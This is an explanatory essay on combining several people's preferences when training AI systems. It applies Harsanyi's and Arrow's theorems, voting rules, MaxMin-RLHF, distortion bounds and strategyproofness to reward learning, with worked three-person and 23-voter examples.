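Rewards inferred from demonstrations have the same weakness. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out that doubling someone's reward function leaves her own best policy unchanged but can change which policy has the highest total reward across people. They recommend methods that give the same result whatever scale each person's rewards are on. One such method rescales each person's rewards so that her worst possible policy scores 0 and her best scores 1. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had proposed limiting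 each person's values to between 0 and 1, and compared this to "one person, one vote".

Equalising removes real differences along with spurious ones. If restaurant A's food would make person 3 ill, and the others merely like it a little more, her loss and each of their gains still count as 1 on the equalised scale. The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose we add option D, which persons 1 and 2 value at −9 and person 3 at 0. D widens the range for persons 1 and 2, so B is worth 0.9 to each of them after equalising. B's total rises to 2.8 while A's stays at 2. B now beats A, even though D comes last and nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

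### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The usual argument for adding up rewards comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

U(x) = Σ_i w_i u_i(x) + c,

if certain conditions hold. Each person's preferences among gambles must satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and so must society's. Whenever everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society must be indifferent too. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), researchers who want AI systems to serve humanity's combined preferences often appeal to this theorem.

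The theorem does not specify what the weights should be. As *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out, a utility function is unique only up to a positive scale and a shift, so multiplying someone's utility by four and dividing her weight by four leaves the weighted sum unchanged. In the three-person example, equal weights select B, but any weight below one half for person 3 selects A. Someone has to decide how a unit of one person's reward compares with a unit of another's, because neither the theorem nor the choice data determines this.

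The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and it fails when people use their own, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that the fixed weights should then be replaced by weights that shift toward the person whose beliefs better predict what happens. Suppose two people share a robot, and one puts the chance of rain at 90% and the other at 10%. Both will gladly agree that the robot should favour the first if it rains and the second if it doesn't, because each expects to be favoured. If their weights start equal, rain shifts them to nine to one in favour of the first. An agreement that both prefer beforehand can leave one of them with very little influence afterwards.

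People also object to the sum on grounds of fairness. If two people need the same medicine equally and there is only one dose, the equally weighted sum is the same whether the first person gets it or a coin toss decides. Many would say the coin toss is fairer. Harsanyi's conditions rule out preferring it for that reason, because they require society to treat gambles as an expected-utility maximiser would.

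### Arrow's theorem and the choice of a voting rule

If rewards can't be compared between people, a system can use rankings instead. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1951, applies to rules that turn any combination of individual rankings into one complete, consistent ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the rule must rank A above B. The order of A and B must also depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

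The theorem doesn't rule out fair collective decisions. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority vote meets every condition, or to rules that use comparable reward sizes, such as the sum. It still applies when rewards are on separate, arbitrary scales, which is why option D could reverse the order of A and B. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that a rule based on rankings should give up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

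That leaves many rules to choose from, and they can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, which pooled reward models approximate, selects C. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes, selects A. Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest of these majorities and selects B.

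Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already use some rule for combining preferences and should choose it openly. They expect this to make systems fairer, catch considerations that a narrow group of raters would miss, and win wider acceptance. In one of their proposals, a model predicts how each rater would score an answer, much as in jury learning. The developer runs the model for a large sample of simulated raters who represent everyone affected, uses a published rule to combine the predicted scores, and trains the chatbot on the result.

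A small technical change can switch the rule without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often replace the raters' votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. Training then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, instead of by Borda count. For the 23 voters, this would produce a three-way tie.

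Social choice theory gives reasons to avoid some rules for combining preferences, though it can't establish which rule is right. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a vote in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed separately, its supporters split, with 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with the most first-place votes. Chatbots produce many nearly identical answers, so a rule for choosing among them should not depend on how many near-copies of an answer are listed. Halpern and colleagues report that ordinary reward training doesn't meet this requirement, and describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar alternatives. To use the correction, someone has to define which answers count as similar.

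They also describe cases in which every rater prefers one answer to another but the trained reward ranks them the other way round. This can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons, which can outweigh a unanimous one.

### Putting the worst-off first

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a chatbot for whichever group of raters it serves worst. The method first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups, each with its own reward model, much as Nikolaidis and colleagues sorted demonstrations into types. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current chatbot and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the original.

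They motivate this with a theorem about chatbots trained on a single pooled reward. If rewards are linear in bounded features and a group's preferences are distinctive enough, the chatbot must fall short of that group's ideal by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group's share of the data shrinks. But no single chatbot can be ideal for groups that want incompatible things, so the theorem isn't by itself a reason to prefer max-min training.

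In their tests, GPT-4 simulated the raters. As the ratio of majority to minority went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70.4% to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. A chatbot trained with the 10:1 reward model beat the original chatbot 55.1% of the time by the majority's standard and 45.1% by the minority's. Max-min training raised these figures to 57.5% and 60.0%. Since the majority lost nothing, the two groups' preferences were probably fairly compatible. They were clearly compatible in an earlier test, where one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones. Neither test covers a case where helping the worst-off group requires a large sacrifice from everyone else, as it did with option C.

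Max-min also needs information that comparisons don't contain. Like a sum, it needs people's units to be comparable, but it needs a common zero point as well. If we add 10 to both of person 3's rewards, A is worth 6 to her and B is worth 10. The predictions about her choices stay the same, and B still has the higher sum. But persons 1 and 2 are now the worst off, so max-min switches to A.

Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild technical conditions, a weighted sum plus a constant is the only way of combining rewards that ranks answers identically for every set of rewards consistent with the preference data. This excludes max-min and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together. Their proof assumes that the same known curve links rewards to choices for everyone, and therefore that people's rewards are in comparable units. The result concerns what the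 data can support, not what is fair, and they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

*MPO* (2025) shows that max-min training can be rewritten as training on a weighted sum whose weights are chosen to be as unfavourable as possible.

### How far comparisons fall short of average welfare

Even if the sum is the right goal, a system trained on anonymous comparisons can fail to maximize it. In the three-person example, persons 1 and 2 pick A 73% of the time and person 3 picks it 2% of the time, so A wins 49.3% of comparisons and narrowly loses to B. The strength of person 3's dislike has very little effect. If A were worth −400 to her, its share would fall only to 48.7%.

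Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same slope β. If each person makes one comparison, then even with unlimited people every method has a distortion of at least

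(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

For β = 1 this is 1.08, so a method can guarantee at most 92% of the best average. The limit falls to 48% for β = 4 and 20% for β = 10. The loss grows as people become more consistent, because the choices of someone who always picks her favourite don't show how much she prefers it.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority of comparisons. For the 23 voters, it would give B with probability 64%, A with 27% and C with 9%. When β is large, ordinary reward training has a distortion of at least about β, which is twice the minimum. If the chatbot also has to stay close to the original model, the distortion of ordinary reward training can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds.

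A system can combine preferences better if it knows which comparisons come from the same person. Suppose A and B each win half the time. Everyone may be indifferent, or half the people may love A and the other half hate it. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases, but asking each person twice can, because indifferent people will often contradict themselves. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, in simplified models, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed, so a system can pursue any welfare goal.

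Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type of user, averaging the rewards and relabelling the data with the result. Per-person vectors could supply those rewards. But averaging them works only if their learned scales are comparable, which is the assumption behind using a shared β. If β differs from person to person, the average again favours decisive people.

When answers can differ by group, the bound can hold for every group at once. Brodkey and colleagues' method does this for groups that a developer lists in advance, even if people belong to several. They tested it on human ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite, the group's distortion approaches 1. Giving groups different answers helps with choices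 such as coffee or tone, but not with decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as the speed limit on a shared street.

### People who are not in the data

If person 3 had never rated anything, all four rules would select A, because someone with no ratings adds nothing to a sum, has no vote, and can't be identified as the worst off.

People who are merely under-represented are easier to help. Suppose a third of the population resembles person 3 but only a tenth of the raters do. The average reward for A in the data is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so A wins, although the true average is −0.67. Weighting each group by its share of the population corrects this, if the group has some raters and they resemble its other members. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting representative citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives. They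 also suggest appointing others to speak for small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to collect.

### Reasons to exaggerate

When a system combines personal rewards into a shared decision, a rater can gain by misreporting her preferences. Suppose person 3 values A at −1. If she answers honestly, she picks B 73% of the time, the sum for A is +1, and A wins. If she instead picks B 98% of the time, the system learns −4 and selects B. She has exaggerated only how strongly she prefers B. The others can respond by choosing their own preferred options just as consistently, which makes the sum equivalent to a majority vote.

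The median is harder to manipulate than the mean. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she reports 0 instead of 3, the mean falls from 5 to 4, closer to her own view, but the median stays at 6. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the three-person example, the median is +1 for A, so A would win no matter how much person 3 stood to lose.

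*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, reward misreporting. With one method that maximises the sum, a single dishonest rater out of k can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something that nobody cares about. But any method that makes honesty everyone's best strategy may achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The reason is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If voters can have any preferences and there are no payments, a rule with three or more possible outcomes that never rewards lying must be a dictatorship.

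Their partial remedy estimates each rater's weights on a set of features, takes the median weight for each feature, and allows cautiously for uncertainty. Raters then gain almost nothing by lying, provided that each supplies enough data and the system can adjust every feature independently. The second condition may not hold for real answers, since a longer answer is usually also more detailed.

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study the same problem with demonstrations. A robot watches several people act, infers their rewards, and then acts to maximise the sum of those rewards. In a small grid world, they computed one person's best demonstration when the robot would also learn from a second person's. Acting naturally was best for her when the two people's wishes overlapped, but when their wishes conflicted, she did better by taking a misleading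 route that exaggerated what she wanted.

But the consequences of people's own actions can keep them honest. In a second paper of the same name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) assume that people care β times as much about the results of their own actions as about the robot's. In a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to M, a misleading action loses a person at least β, and the most she can gain from the robot's choice is M, so she never benefits from lying if β is greater than M. Smaller values of β help too. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth when β rises from 0 to 1.

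A commuter who takes a slow route to influence a traffic system arrives late each time, which discourages her from misrepresenting her preferences. The comparisons used to train chatbots lack this protection, because a paid rater loses nothing by exaggerating her opinion of an answer.
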